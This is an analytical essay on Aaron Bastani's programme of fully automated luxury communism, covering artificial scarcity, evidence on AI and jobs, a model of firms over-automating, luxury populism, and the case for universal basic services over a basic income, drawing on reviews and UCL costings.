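# Aaron Bastani's political programme for automation: luxury populism, universal basic services and public ownership

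## Bastani's book and its claim that politics decides who gains from automation

Aaron Bastani (born 1984) is a British socialist writer and broadcaster. He helped organise the 2010 student protests against higher tuition fees, co-founded the left-wing outlet Novara Media in 2011, and in 2015 completed a doctorate on protest in austerity Britain. He first used the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" in a Novara video in 2014. Verso published his book of that name in June 2019, while the socialist Jeremy Corbyn led the Labour Party and a left-wing government in Britain still looked possible. *Could fully automated luxury communism ever work?* (2019), an interview about the book in the magazine Huck, counted him among the "eminent figures of the pro-Corbyn left".

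Bastani starts from five crises, listed by the critic Gabriel Levy in a September 2019 review: climate change, scarce resources, ageing populations, a "surplus of the global poor", and machines that put people out of work. He compares them with two earlier upheavals, the arrival of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and calls the present wave of technology the Third Disruption. Five middle chapters follow it through labour, energy, raw materials, health and food. The political programme fills only the last part, about 60 of some 240 pages according to Barnes & Noble's contents list. Bastani uses the name Fully Automated Luxury Communism, or FALC, for the society that could eventually result, one without work or scarcity, in which labour and leisure merge. In the short term, he told Huck, the left should pursue something "akin to socialism or radical social democracy". Wage labour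 and production for profit would fall away later, as technology undermined them.

### How scarcity becomes political

Bastani bases his central political argument on falling costs. He argues that as competition drives firms to innovate and replace workers with machines, the marginal cost of many things, meaning the cost of producing one more unit, falls towards zero. For a digital file it is already close to zero. Bastani calls this condition extreme supply. He expects it to spread from information to labour, because a firm can copy software that does a job, and to energy, because sunlight is free once solar panels are installed.

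A firm cannot survive on a price of zero, however. It has to charge more than the next copy costs, and where copies are plentiful it can do that only by keeping some people out, usually through copyright, patents and paywalls. Bastani calls this artificial scarcity. He writes that "capitalism pursues a form of rationing in order to ensure profits", a line quoted in Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, a hostile review by a self-described free-market economist. If a shortage comes from a rule, people can change the rule. Bastani therefore claims on page 243 that scarcity is moving "from inevitable certainty to political imposition", and his programme rests on the conclusion that ownership and policy decide who benefits from the machines.

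A medicine is a good test, and Bastani himself discusses artificial scarcity in his chapter on health. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company spends £1 billion developing a drug that costs £2 a course to make, and that a million people need it. If the company charges £2, they can all have the drug, but it never recovers the £1 billion. Because a patent keeps rivals out, the company instead charges £2,000, sells to the 600,000 patients whose insurers or governments will pay, and takes in about £1.2 billion more than it spends on manufacturing. The other 400,000 go without, although making the drug for each of them would cost only £2. A state could instead fund the £1 billion from taxes, own the formula and give the drug to everyone who needs it, at a total cost of £1.002 billion.

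The same sum shows the limit of the argument. The pills are plentiful, but the research behind them took chemists, laboratories and years. Extreme supply describes only the copies made after the first. Someone has to pay for the first under any system of ownership, though politics can settle who pays and who gets the drug.

The Quillette reviewer rejects an earlier step in Bastani's argument, that capitalism copes badly with plenty. Supermarkets sell hundreds of once-expensive goods for very little and make their money on high volume and low margins. The founders of Google and Facebook grew rich from services that are free to users. Plenty can put firms out of business, as online booking did to most travel agents, but the reviewer considers this ordinary creative destruction and accuses Bastani of mistaking a threat to particular firms for a threat to capitalism.

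That is right about groceries, and it is a serious problem for any claim that abundance alone will end capitalism. It is a weaker objection to the claim that politics decides who gains from automation. Competition lowers grocery prices because no shop can stop another from selling tinned tomatoes, but a patent holder can stop rivals from selling a drug. The question of who gains also arises with free online services, whose owners still collect the profits and the data. Bastani told Huck that big data could serve "an all-consuming surveillance state" or help to plan a free bus network, depending on the politics around it.

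Levy objects from the left. He denies that there is any turning point between past scarcity and future plenty, arguing that capitalism has manufactured scarcity throughout its history. He writes that the Irish famine of the 1840s began with a real harvest failure, which social structures and trade policy turned into a catastrophe. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who found that people starved because food was in the wrong place and under the wrong people's control, and seldom because there was too little of it. If Levy is right, his argument strengthens Bastani's claim about politics, since rules kept people hungry long before software existed, but it weakens Bastani's account of a historical break between scarcity and plenty. The world already had the means to feed itself in the twentieth century and failed to, which is a reason to doubt that plenty of other things will change who benefits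 now.

### How much is left to choose

Bastani insists that the outcome is open. "This is not inevitable; it has to be politically contested," he told Huck. But later in the same interview he said, "The technologies are coming," and Levy quotes him (p. 191) calling the return of "the people" as the main political actor "inevitable". These statements are consistent only if people choose what follows through politics after the machines have arrived and the old order has failed. That is a real choice, but a narrower one than his phrase suggests, because others will have settled which machines to build. His plan for state-led decarbonisation assumes a wider choice, in which governments decide what to build and by when.

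Levy criticises Bastani most strongly on this point. Bastani does write that technology "depends on the political, ethical and social context from which it emerges" (p. 237), but only in the last chapter, after five chapters in which technology looks like a progressive force that needs the right government. Levy counters that electricity markets under big corporations deprived wind and solar power of funds for decades, that drug companies cornered the market in cheap generic treatments, and that states and corporations turned the internet, which its pioneers had imagined as a global collective, into an instrument of control.

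A recent version of the objection targets AI itself. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, responds to a proposal, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, to move half the stock of the big AI laboratories into a public fund. The article argues that AI is a weapon of class war, designed to cheapen labour, and that nationalising it would not change that.

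How much this weakens Bastani's argument depends on the technology. A drug developed for profit works just as well when a health service owns the formula, but software built to time warehouse workers to the second does not become liberating when the warehouse gets a new owner. For tools like this, taking ownership of the finished product would be too late, so under Bastani's programme the government would also need a say in research and design.

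### Jobs in 2026

FALC also requires labour to become as plentiful as information. Bastani rejects the usual reply that new jobs replace old ones, because 80% of today's professions already existed a century ago. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an old profession can take on millions of new workers. Employment data are better evidence, and call centres are an obvious place to start because chatbots do much the same work.

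*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, put global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Only eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009 showed a fall from a year earlier, and they were the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries other white-collar work kept growing, but only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

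The Philippines, which depends on this trade more than most countries, has not followed the global pattern. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). One explanation, which University of Virginia economist Emma Harrington gave to Fortune (2026), is that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. If so, some of the jobs lost in rich countries have moved to the Philippines, and the Philippine and global figures can both be right.

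The effect is hard to find across whole economies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected entry-level jobs to suffer (relayed in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). The explanation in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) is that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without replacing the jobs themselves.

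The documented harm is a shrinking occupation and lower pay for many who leave it. A party could truthfully tell voters now that this raises the question of who gains from automation, but not that work is ending. These findings don't refute a forecast about the next few decades, and employment figures are a poor guide to what more capable systems will do.

### Why firms might automate against their own interest

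Some employers are nevertheless making deep job cuts. Block, a payments company, laid off nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite the case in *The AI Layoff Trap* and ask why firms that see the danger would keep cutting jobs, given that laid-off workers are also customers.

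Their model has several identical firms selling the same product. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm money but removes part of that worker's spending, and all the firms share that loss equally. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a task saves £30 but removes £50 of spending. A firm that automates a task saves £30 and loses only £5 in sales, so it automates whatever its rivals do. Once all ten have automated, each has saved £30 a task but lost £50, so all would have been better off not automating. A firm that held back alone would still have lost £45 in sales because of its rivals' automation, and would have saved nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement not to automate does not help, because each firm still does better by breaking it.

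In the fuller version, each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms may stop part of the way. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the spending lost per task, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* is how steeply the difficulty rises. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. In one of the paper's illustrations, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, workers spend half their income in the sector, and *k* equals the wage. The firms then automate 65% of their tasks, although 35% would maximise their combined profit. More competitors widen the gap. Better AI also widens it, because each firm chases market share that its rivals are chasing too. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss.

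Most of the familiar remedies do not close the gap. A universal basic income guarantees a minimum standard of living, but in the model it pays the same whatever a firm decides, so it does not change the decision. A tax on profits reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion, so the best choice stays the same. Retraining and shares for workers close part of the gap. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss a firm inflicts on its rivals, closes it fully. In the seven-firm illustration, this tax is 30% of the wage.

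The model is simple, with one sector and one period, and its money measures understate what consumers gain from cheaper goods. Its result also depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a structural vulnerability, and do not claim to diagnose an active crisis.

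The model only partly supports Bastani. In it, employers acting sensibly and with full foresight can still produce a result that none of them wants, and only a binding rule prevents it. This is a stronger case for politics than his argument from artificial scarcity. By the logic of the monopoly case, a single public owner of a sector would also take the whole loss into account. But the tax works by slowing automation, and Bastani wants full automation. The model also counts against leaving the machines to the market and sharing the proceeds afterwards, because by then firms have already automated too much.

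### Bastani on AI since 2025

Bastani made his best-documented recent remarks on AI while interviewing Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* is about OpenAI, in Novara Media's *Silicon Valley Insider Exposes Cult-Like AI Companies* (2025). The machine transcript, Coconote's *AI Industry and Society Impact*, does not label the speakers, but his questions are easy to tell from her answers. He said the vast sums going into AI made sense to him only as a bid for monopoly, in which whoever got there first would control "the most transformational technology since the steam engine". He also compared the boom to the tulip mania of seventeenth-century Holland, and said the dot-com bubble had at least rested on a plausible business, selling goods online. He suggested that politicians who promise savings in the health service from AI find the term convenient because it has no precise meaning.

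The monopoly remark applies his argument about artificial scarcity to the companies that build the technology. The tulip remark is hard to reconcile with that argument, because if AI were only a mania, cheap machine labour would be much further off than he implied in 2019, when he told Huck that AI and machine learning were among the technologies "already unfolding in the present". A year after the first conversation, he interviewed Hao again for Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life*. In its introduction, Novara calls AI the most disruptive technology of the century and lists jobs, resource use and resistance among the topics. The introduction is Novara's copy, so it isn't evidence that Bastani has dropped the tulip comparison.

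Bastani also debated capitalism and automation in London in autumn 2025 with Zoltan Istvan, who was campaigning to be governor of California. In the published account, *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, Istvan (2025) agrees that abundance will probably dissolve capitalism in the end, but he would keep it for as long as possible. He writes that Bastani "wants to leap straight to" the endpoint. In 2019, however, Bastani described a slower transition that began with a long period of social democracy, under governments that would have to win elections.

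## Luxury populism: winning a majority by promising abundance

Bastani plans to win those elections through luxury populism, which means building a majority by promising ordinary people abundance instead of restraint. He sets out the strategy in chapter 9 (pp. 185–200), where he writes that "a populist politics is necessary" (p. 187). The transhumanist David Wood praised the book in a review for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), but admitted that "populist" had worried him more than "communist". He associated populism with demagogues who decide which citizens are the real people, though he concluded that Bastani meant something else.

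### Who "the people" are

The usual academic account of left populism comes from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. As *People class democracy* (2024) summarises it, a politician who sets "the people" against "an elite" can join many separate unmet demands, over rents and hospital waits for example, into one conflict with those in power. On this view, politics has to assemble the people. Bastani's book takes a similar line. *Bruce Robinson reviews Aaron Bastani's 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* (2019), a hostile review from the Marxist group Workers' Liberty, quotes a passage in which Bastani writes that the people are not "a permanent and immutable entity" but have their roots in "certain kinds of assembly, social trait or capacity".

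A nationalist could say the same and choose different traits. Robinson says Bastani recognises this but gives no clear rule in the book for choosing the right ones.

Bastani did give Huck a rule for who belongs to his political subject. It covers "anybody who has to work to live", together with the unemployed and people unable to work, which means everyone who does not live off capital or rents. The rule includes a migrant care worker and excludes a native-born landlord, which separates him from the populist right. It is also the old definition of the working class, as he said himself. *Left populism after left populism* (2026) describes a whole generation in similar terms. It distinguishes the post-Marxists of the 1980s, "populists of choice" who were glad to leave class politics behind, from the young socialists of the 2010s, "populists of necessity" who borrowed from Laclau and Mouffe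 because class had become so hard to navigate.

The rule fits some voters badly. A retired shop manager who owns her house and draws a pension invested in shares lives partly off capital, though few people would call her a capitalist. Ageing is one of Bastani's five crises, so there will be more voters like her, and they have reason to worry when a party talks about public ownership of industries.

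Bastani drew his sharpest contrast with the right in the title of a University of Brighton talk, *Luxury Communism vs Scarcity Nativism* (2020). Nativists argue that there are too few houses and hospital beds, so natives should come first. Bastani replies that the shortage is itself a political choice.

### What they are promised

Bastani writes on page 192, in a passage Levy quotes, "Promise them what they deserve – promise everything." He told Huck that people from Sunderland or Belfast who walk through London and see money everywhere should be able to have the same. His main practical promise is universal basic services.

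Bastani opposes environmentalists who ask people to live with less. He complains that the green movement of the twentieth century "unwisely echoed the claim that 'small is beautiful'" and treated a retreat from modernity as the only way to save the planet. He told Exeposé (2019), the University of Exeter's student newspaper, that his book was part of a break with "deep green thinking". His alternative, which he calls "red-green", rests on his belief that economies cannot decarbonise quickly unless working people understand that it is in their own interest.

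A government that wants a commuter to drive less can raise fuel duty, which costs her money at once, or run free electric buses, which save her money. Both cut emissions, but she is much more likely to vote for the buses. Even Elaine Graham-Leigh, who rejects most of the book in her review for the socialist site Counterfire, agrees that blaming climate change on individual consumption can serve to justify attacks on working-class living standards. This does not settle whether there is enough clean energy to keep the promise of abundance. Bastani also told Huck that a green economy "means more work", which is hard to promote alongside his aim of abolishing work, though it makes sense if the wind farms have to be built first.

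*Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, attacks the promise of abundance. It argues that beyond a certain level, more wealth does not make people report being happier, so giving everyone a billionaire's consumption would damage the planet for little gain. It accuses Bastani of equating luxury with wellbeing, neglecting friendship and community, and sharing the neoliberal idea that freedom means the capacity to consume.

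The philosopher Tom Whyman adds a logical problem in his Outline article *Luxury is shit*. He discusses a $750,000 watch worn by the rapper Drake, which in his view exists to show other people that they can't afford one. He argues that if everybody could have the best, it would no longer be the best, so luxury for all is self-defeating.

Both objections depend on what Bastani means by luxury, and he is vague about it. New Socialist's *FALC and its Discontents* observes that luxury gets the least attention of any word in the book's title. Bastani defines it as "an excess beyond the necessary", and critics have good reason to quote his claim that people will "lead lives equivalent – if we so wish – to those of today's billionaires" (p. 189).

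His more practical statements are about free time and public facilities more than possessions. In a 2019 interview, The Quietus' *Red Player One*, he said most of what circulates among the very rich is unnecessary, since everyone else manages without it. Asked whether people would be bored without jobs, he talked about Aristotle's idea of flourishing, a shorter working week, free football facilities and local swimming pools. The book also proposes replacing GDP with an Abundance Index, which David Wood quotes at length. It would cover carbon emissions, energy efficiency, the falling cost of energy, resources and labour, the spread of universal basic services, leisure time, health, lifespan and how happy people say they are, but not possessions.

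On that evidence, Bastani mostly means free time and security, and the objections lose much of their force. An afternoon off is no worse when the neighbours have one too, and probably better, because friends can spend it together. Diminishing returns are also a poor argument against promising more to people who have little, since they gain most from each extra pound. But voters who hear "luxury" will not have seen this evidence. The slogan attracts attention by suggesting a billionaire's life, while the programme offers something closer to a good leisure centre and rent-free housing.

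### How power is won

Some people who accept the scale of the coming crises would leave the response to experts. Bastani calls this impulse "understandable if not excusable". He admits that replacing one set of policymakers with another is far easier than building a mass movement, but he thinks a settlement imposed without mass consent "simply won't endure".

He also rules out a revolutionary party on the Russian model of 1917. He writes that FALC will not come "by storming the Winter Palace" and accuses Leninism of "ignoring a world whose ideas and technologies are hugely changed" (p. 196). Graham-Leigh replies that workers are the people who have to sell their labour to live, whatever machines they use, so Lenin's thinking about how they should organise still matters. Bastani gave Huck a similar definition, so it is harder for him to dismiss her point as out of date.

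He is less clear about what should replace such a party. Robinson points out that he writes "the party form… makes increasingly little sense" but calls for "a workers' party against work" a few lines later.

Bastani argues that elections matter because most people's jobs and families leave them time to be politically active only briefly. They do care about politics, he says, but they "can not afford to care", and the most exploited people often become open to new ideas about how society could work only around elections. A left that wants to reach them has to be ready then, with an offer they can grasp quickly.

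Levy calls this "a dismal, conservative perspective". He replies that the big political shifts of recent decades came from mass movements such as the Arab Spring, the Greek protests against austerity and the crowds that brought down the Soviet bloc. In rich countries, trade unions, the women's movement and environmental campaigners won changes that parliaments took up only afterwards. He also asks who is doing the promising when Bastani says to promise people everything. Levy thinks communism needs millions of people to take part, not just listen to politicians' promises.

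Levy is right about where large demands come from, but his examples are less useful as a guide to delivering them. Crowds can bring down a government in a week, but a free bus network needs a budget every year, and that takes a majority in parliament. In his own examples from rich countries, the movement came first and the legislation later. Bastani's weakness is that he offers little for the years between elections. His argument is also circular, because people need some free time to fight for the programme, and free time is one of the things it would provide. Voting avoids this problem only because it takes so little time.

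Other reviewers ask who would defeat the opposition. In *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, the sociologist Mark Featherstone finds "no real theory of power or class struggle" in the book. He asks why elites would stop enforcing artificial scarcity when they profit from it and already have the laws to do so. Sarah Jaffe, writing in Bookforum, calls Bastani's transitional politics "essentially, Corbynism" and wishes he had admitted how fierce the fight would be to get even that far. The economist Grace Blakeley had told her that, by some estimates, fear of a Corbyn government was driving more money out of Britain than fear of a no-deal Brexit.

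On pages 242–243 of the book, as Featherstone acknowledges, Bastani makes the transition depend on political will and says communists will have to struggle to be heard. This answers the charge that he thinks victory is automatic, but it doesn't explain how his side would win.

He went further in The Quietus, where he argued that factories, houses and universities cannot leave the country and that a tax on financial transactions could slow capital flight. He said the rich like living in London and would accept a somewhat higher income tax, but are really frightened by "the infringement of private property". This is plausible, and it is a problem for his programme, which would bring much of the economy into public ownership and so, by his own account, provoke the wealthy where they are most likely to fight back.

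In an otherwise warm 2019 review for openDemocracy, Oli Mould writes that local communities, with all their different cultures and political views, are missing from Bastani's story. He compares Bastani's populism with Mouffe's and warns that without democratic participation at community level it could repeat the mistakes of reactionary populism. The book's nearest answer is its local economic policy, under which councils would favour worker-owned firms. That would give people a say at work, but Mould is asking how they would shape the programme itself.

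### Labour's defeat in December 2019

Six months after the book came out, Labour fought a general election on a programme that overlapped with the book's, including free broadband for everyone by 2030. Labour's share of the vote fell from 40% in 2017 to 32%, and it won its fewest seats since 1935.

Mullan, in *Fully Automated Vulgar Marxism*, written for the website Spiked a month later, points out that Bastani's promise of five free services went much further than Labour's pledges, and that Bastani made even less attempt to cost it. He also reports that Bastani and his colleagues were reluctant to see the result as a rejection of their approach. Mullan is hostile to Bastani's programme, and the election is a poor test of it. Labour had won 40% under the same leader two years earlier on a similar platform, and Brexit dominated the 2019 campaign, so it is impossible to say how many votes the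 party lost because of the promises themselves.

Still, Labour offered more in 2019 than in 2017 and did worse. To "promise everything" is good advice if voters distrust politicians for offering too little, but if they distrust politicians who offer a lot, each new promise makes the others harder to believe. New Socialist recalls how venomously the British press attacked the 2019 manifesto, although its promises would have been only a modest advance by the standards of Europe's remaining social democracies. A party campaigning on luxury for all could expect worse attacks and would need a convincing answer on cost.

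Before Labour's defeat, Bastani had said that the only failure he would find "mind-blowing" was failure in government. He had in mind Syriza, the Greek left party that took office in 2015 and then accepted the austerity it had opposed. He gave his Brighton talk a month after the defeat. Its abstract lists Corbyn among the signs of the radical left's return, does not mention the defeat, and ends with a call for "new utopias".

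Corbyn's defeat left the strategy without an obvious party. In August 2025 the New Statesman (2025) suggested the Greens, which it thought had a chance to build a lasting populism of the left. It also noted a change of tone at Greenpeace UK, which had asked its followers online whether they knew that one of Britain's richest billionaires was "destroying our oceans with plastic". openDemocracy's *Why a populist Left should rally around a green democratic transformation* had already proposed ecological transition as the cause that could unite the people against an oligarchy. The Greens are an unexpected choice because Bastani defined his populism against green politics. In this campaign, Greenpeace blames a billionaire instead of shoppers, which drops the part of green politics he disliked most, but it does not yet promise abundance.

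### Refusing data centres

In November 2026, American voters could act on their feelings about AI through 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Nearly all the measures went against the data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

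Part of this is the grievance Bastani's strategy needs, that the town bears the burdens while the profits go elsewhere. But the voters responded by refusing the data centres. In the example of luxury populism Bastani gave to Huck, Indigenous movements in North America opposed a pipeline and fracking, but also proposed renewable energy that the community would own. The data-centre votes included no such counter-proposal. In American politics, the demand for a share appears in a national proposal, the public AI fund that Bernie Sanders backs, rather than in these local votes.

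The measures were about restricting construction, so they can't show how many of the same people would have accepted a data centre in return for a share of the proceeds. The complaints are a better guide. Cheap power or a yearly payment might win over a family worried about its electricity bill. Either would do much less for neighbours worried about their water and air, because a publicly owned data centre would need cooling too.

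## Universal basic services instead of a universal basic income

Bastani's main offer to voters is universal basic services (UBS), essentials that the state pays for through taxation and provides to everyone free at the point of use. Britain already runs the National Health Service and its schools this way. The book lists housing, transport, education, healthcare and information, as Isocracy's *Universal Basic Services and a Federal Job Guarantee (UBS-FJG)* sets out. The better-known alternative is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Either would make a decent life depend less on having a job, and Bastani used to see some merit in UBI.

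### The 2017 costing

The idea took shape at University College London's Institute for Global Prosperity, where Portes, Reed and Percy (2017) listed seven basic services in *Social prosperity for the future*. Britain already had three of them in some form: healthcare, education, and legal and democratic services. Portes, Reed and Percy costed the other four. The last two columns below give weekly amounts in pounds, first for someone who uses the service and then for each person if the state shared out the same money as cash.

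| Service | What the state would provide | Cost a year | Value to a user | Same money as cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.5 million rent-free social homes; council tax relief and utilities for social tenants | £13.0bn | £86.87 | £3.85 |
| Food | A third of all meals for 2.2 million households | £4.0bn | £12.96 | £1.19 |
| Transport | Free local buses | £5.2bn | £21.20 | £1.54 |
| Information | Basic phone, broadband and TV licence | £19.9bn | £5.43 | £5.88 |
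| Total | | £42.2bn | £126.46 | £12.47 |

The total cost came to 2.3% of GDP. To raise it, Portes and colleagues would cut the amount a person can earn tax-free from £11,500 to £4,300. The poorest tenth of households would gain about 30% of their income. The average taxpayer in the richer 60% would receive services worth £20.21 a week and pay £40.63 more in tax, which is awkward for a strategy that promises most people more. Bastani would instead fund the services by raising the top rates of income tax, taxing financial transactions, and taxing capital gains at least as heavily as wages.

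When an interviewer asked Bastani whether he had costed his own proposal, he said he had not, and pointed to the UCL figures. The £42 billion does not cover his whole programme, because it excludes the free university and national care service he also promises.

### From cash to services

In September 2016 Jeremy Corbyn suggested that Labour might adopt a UBI. Bastani responded in *Money for nothing?*, a post for the London Review of Books. He wrote that a universal income could "set us free" by strengthening workers against employers and paying carers a wage. But he thought it made sense only if housing, education and healthcare also became free, since cash is little help to someone whose rent takes more than half their wages. He wanted both then, but by the time of the book he had chosen services over a UBI. He made the case for services again in *A socialist perspective on the pursuit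 of happiness*, a TED talk released in January 2023, and in *The left should champion universal basic services, not UBI*, published in the New Statesman that June.

Bastani's articles do not support the Quillette reviewer's claim that he rejects UBI mostly because Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, two free-market economists he dislikes, supported versions of it. He named both men in 2016, but his point was that Friedman saw a universal income as a way to bring markets into services the state then ran. A government would be doing this if, for example, it paid everyone £50 a week and started charging for visits to the doctor. Bastani mentions neither economist in the talk or the New Statesman article, where he gives different reasons for rejecting UBI.

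The same suspicion could fall on UBS. Portes and colleagues would let private companies supply the services, and they count it as an advantage that users could still be better off if basic pay fell by up to 30%, a cut many employers would welcome.

### Bastani's case against a basic income

Bastani argues in his TED talk that "an affordable UBI is ineffective, and an effective UBI is unaffordable." In the New Statesman he cites a planned English pilot that would pay 30 people £1,600 a month. Paying the same amount to all 38 million people of working age would cost £730 billion a year. He admits that nobody proposes this, and also considers a scheme that the pressure group Compass modelled in 2016. It would have paid working-age adults £244 a month on top of existing benefits and added more than £170 billion to public spending. In the model, child poverty fell from 16% to 10%, and pensioner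 poverty hardly changed.

Bastani treats this as a poor return, but it would lift more than a third of poor children out of poverty, and he offers no equivalent estimate for services. In *Why ‘Universal Basic Services’ is no alternative to Basic Income*, the economist Guy Standing, a longtime advocate of basic income, also objects that critics quote the gross cost even though the state would take much of the money back from higher earners in tax. If the state pays a lawyer £3,000 and raises her tax bill by the same amount, the gross cost is £3,000 but the net cost is zero.

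UCL's own modelling gives Bastani better support. Portes and colleagues tested a taxable payment of £20 a week to everyone, on top of the services. It cost £44.5 billion, more than all four services together. The poorest tenth gained only £3.13 a week, because the payment replaced part of their existing benefits and used up the rest of the tax-free allowance.

Bastani writes that for £170 billion Britain could instead have free university, a care service for young and old, free public transport, public broadband and abundant social housing, but he doesn't break down the figure. He also thinks services would do things that cash cannot. People on a basic income might commute less, but a government that wants to decarbonise by 2040 has to plan, and bus routes and well-insulated homes are far easier to plan than people's purchases. He also asks why a UBI meant to reward women's unpaid care work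 should pay men the same, and why anyone would fund what amounts to a job so haphazardly.

He adds that voters already understand free public services, and that even most Conservative voters favour public ownership of energy, water and the Royal Mail. Their support is evidence for public ownership more than for free provision, since someone who wants a public water company may still expect a bill. In the TED talk he cites two Swedish researchers who found the least hardship and inequality in countries with universal welfare systems, which also keep the support of the middle class. But a UBI is universal too, so this finding is an argument against means-testing rather than a reason to prefer services to cash.

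### Twelve pounds a week

Shared equally among about 66 million people, £42 billion comes to roughly £640 a year each in cash, or £12 a week. By UCL's figures, the same money spent on services is worth £126 a week to someone who uses all four. Portes and colleagues explain the tenfold gap by saying that services are worth more to their users than they cost to provide.

Most of the gap exists simply because the cash goes to everyone, while the most valuable services go to a few. Free housing accounts for nearly £87 of the £126, but only 1.5 million households would get a new home. A homeowner who drives to work and never goes hungry would receive only the phone, broadband and TV licence, worth £5.43 a week, and would be better off with the £12. Information is the only service in the package that nearly everybody would use, and for that service the cash is worth slightly more.

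A fairer test would be to give the cash to the same people. If the state divided the £13 billion housing budget among the 2.7 million households in new and existing social homes, each would get about £93 a week, which is more than the £87 at which UCL values a free home. On these figures, providing free housing is no more efficient than giving cash. The case for providing it has to rest on the homes themselves, which cash would not build and which the public would still own after paying off the debt.

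### Why free services lead to public ownership

Bastani wants services to be state-owned as well as free. A free service can be privately run, as when a council abolishes bus fares and pays a private operator for every passenger. He bases his case for state ownership on his forecast that energy, information and labour will keep getting cheaper.

Suppose (with invented figures) that the state pays a company £20 a month to connect each home to broadband, and the company's costs fall from £15 to £5. The company keeps the extra £10 a month until somebody renegotiates the contract. If the public owned the network, the saving would go to taxpayers or pay for faster connections. Bastani asked his TED audience whether these trends should support basic services or "prop up shareholders", and in the New Statesman he would eventually add energy to his list of basic services for the same reason. The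 Quillette reviewer is therefore right that UBS is also a way to enlarge the state's role in the economy, and Bastani says so himself. His argument is weaker where costs are not falling, or where regular competitive bidding would force a private supplier to pass the savings on.

### Choice and means tests

If the state must give something to everyone, the Quillette reviewer prefers cash, because people can spend it as they like. He describes UBS as a UBI with every pound earmarked in advance, plus a large new bureaucracy to run it.

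In *Leftist Benefits are In-Kind, Actually*, an article for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, Nicholson answers that this freedom is only formal when the cash does not cover the basics. The $1,000 a month that Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 presidential campaign was less than the average American rent. Nobody happily gives up housing to spend the money on something else. And if every tenant has more cash, landlords can take it by raising rents.

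This reply is strong for housing but weak for personal goods such as coats. Will Stronge of the think tank Autonomy, whom Bastani interviewed in July 2023 for Novara Media's *Is It Time for a Universal Basic Income?*, discusses surveys that asked the British public what everyone needs in *UBS* (Stronge, 2020). The answers included a warm waterproof coat, a washing machine, children's toys and presents once a year. They also change over time. In 1983, 43% of people called a telephone a necessity, and in 2012, 77% did. A council can run a bus service, but few parents would want it to choose their children's presents. Nicholson concedes that needs are hard to define, and that officials who define them bring their own assumptions about class, race and gender.

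Supporters of UBS mostly accept that people need cash too. Portes and colleagues call UBS and UBI complementary. Anna Coote, who co-wrote a book making the case for UBS, rejects UBI in LabourList's *Starmer hasn’t backed universal basic income. Here’s why he is right* (2020) but favours a cheaper guaranteed income scheme. These views are closer to Bastani's position in 2016, which was services first and cash as well, than to a straight choice between services and cash.

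Bastani answers that universal services need less bureaucracy because nobody has to check who qualifies. Standing replies that UCL's free food and housing are not universal. The meals go to households short of food and the homes to those in need, so officials would have to test for both. He cites a government estimate that people who move from means-tested benefits into low-paid work end up only 20% better off, and a family that also lost its free meals would gain even less.

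Portes and colleagues acknowledge that neither service would be universal. They also estimated that a food programme open to anyone, with public canteens and food boxes, would cost £21.2 billion a year, about five times the £4 billion for the version with an eligibility test. Bastani does not face this problem with food, which is not on his list, but he does with housing.

### Housing and care

Machines may one day build a house for very little money, but they can't make more land in central London, so more people will always want a free flat there than one in a remote village. If nobody pays rent, the London flats have to be allocated by a waiting list or a test of need.

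The 1.5 million homes UCL proposed would have housed 30% of the poorest tenth of households and 25% of the next tenth. At £189,000 each, they would have cost £283.5 billion to build. Portes and colleagues assumed that the government could borrow this for 30 years at 1.8% interest, which makes the repayments £12.3 billion a year. At 5% interest, they would be about £18.4 billion a year.

In 2023, Bastani called for enough public housing to meet demand and hold down prices, a more modest goal than a free home for all. When asked at TED where he expected the most resistance, he said housing, because the British and American economies depend on speculative investment in it. He said house prices would have to stop rising so that wages could catch up, and cited a survey in which most British homeowners were content with that. Homeowners who are relying on their house to pay for their old age may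 feel differently.

Scarce land also makes cash a bad remedy. When supply can't grow, giving tenants more money tends to push up rents, as Nicholson warns, whereas building a public home adds to the supply. Although housing is probably the hardest service to make universal, it is probably also where Bastani has the best case for preferring services to cash.

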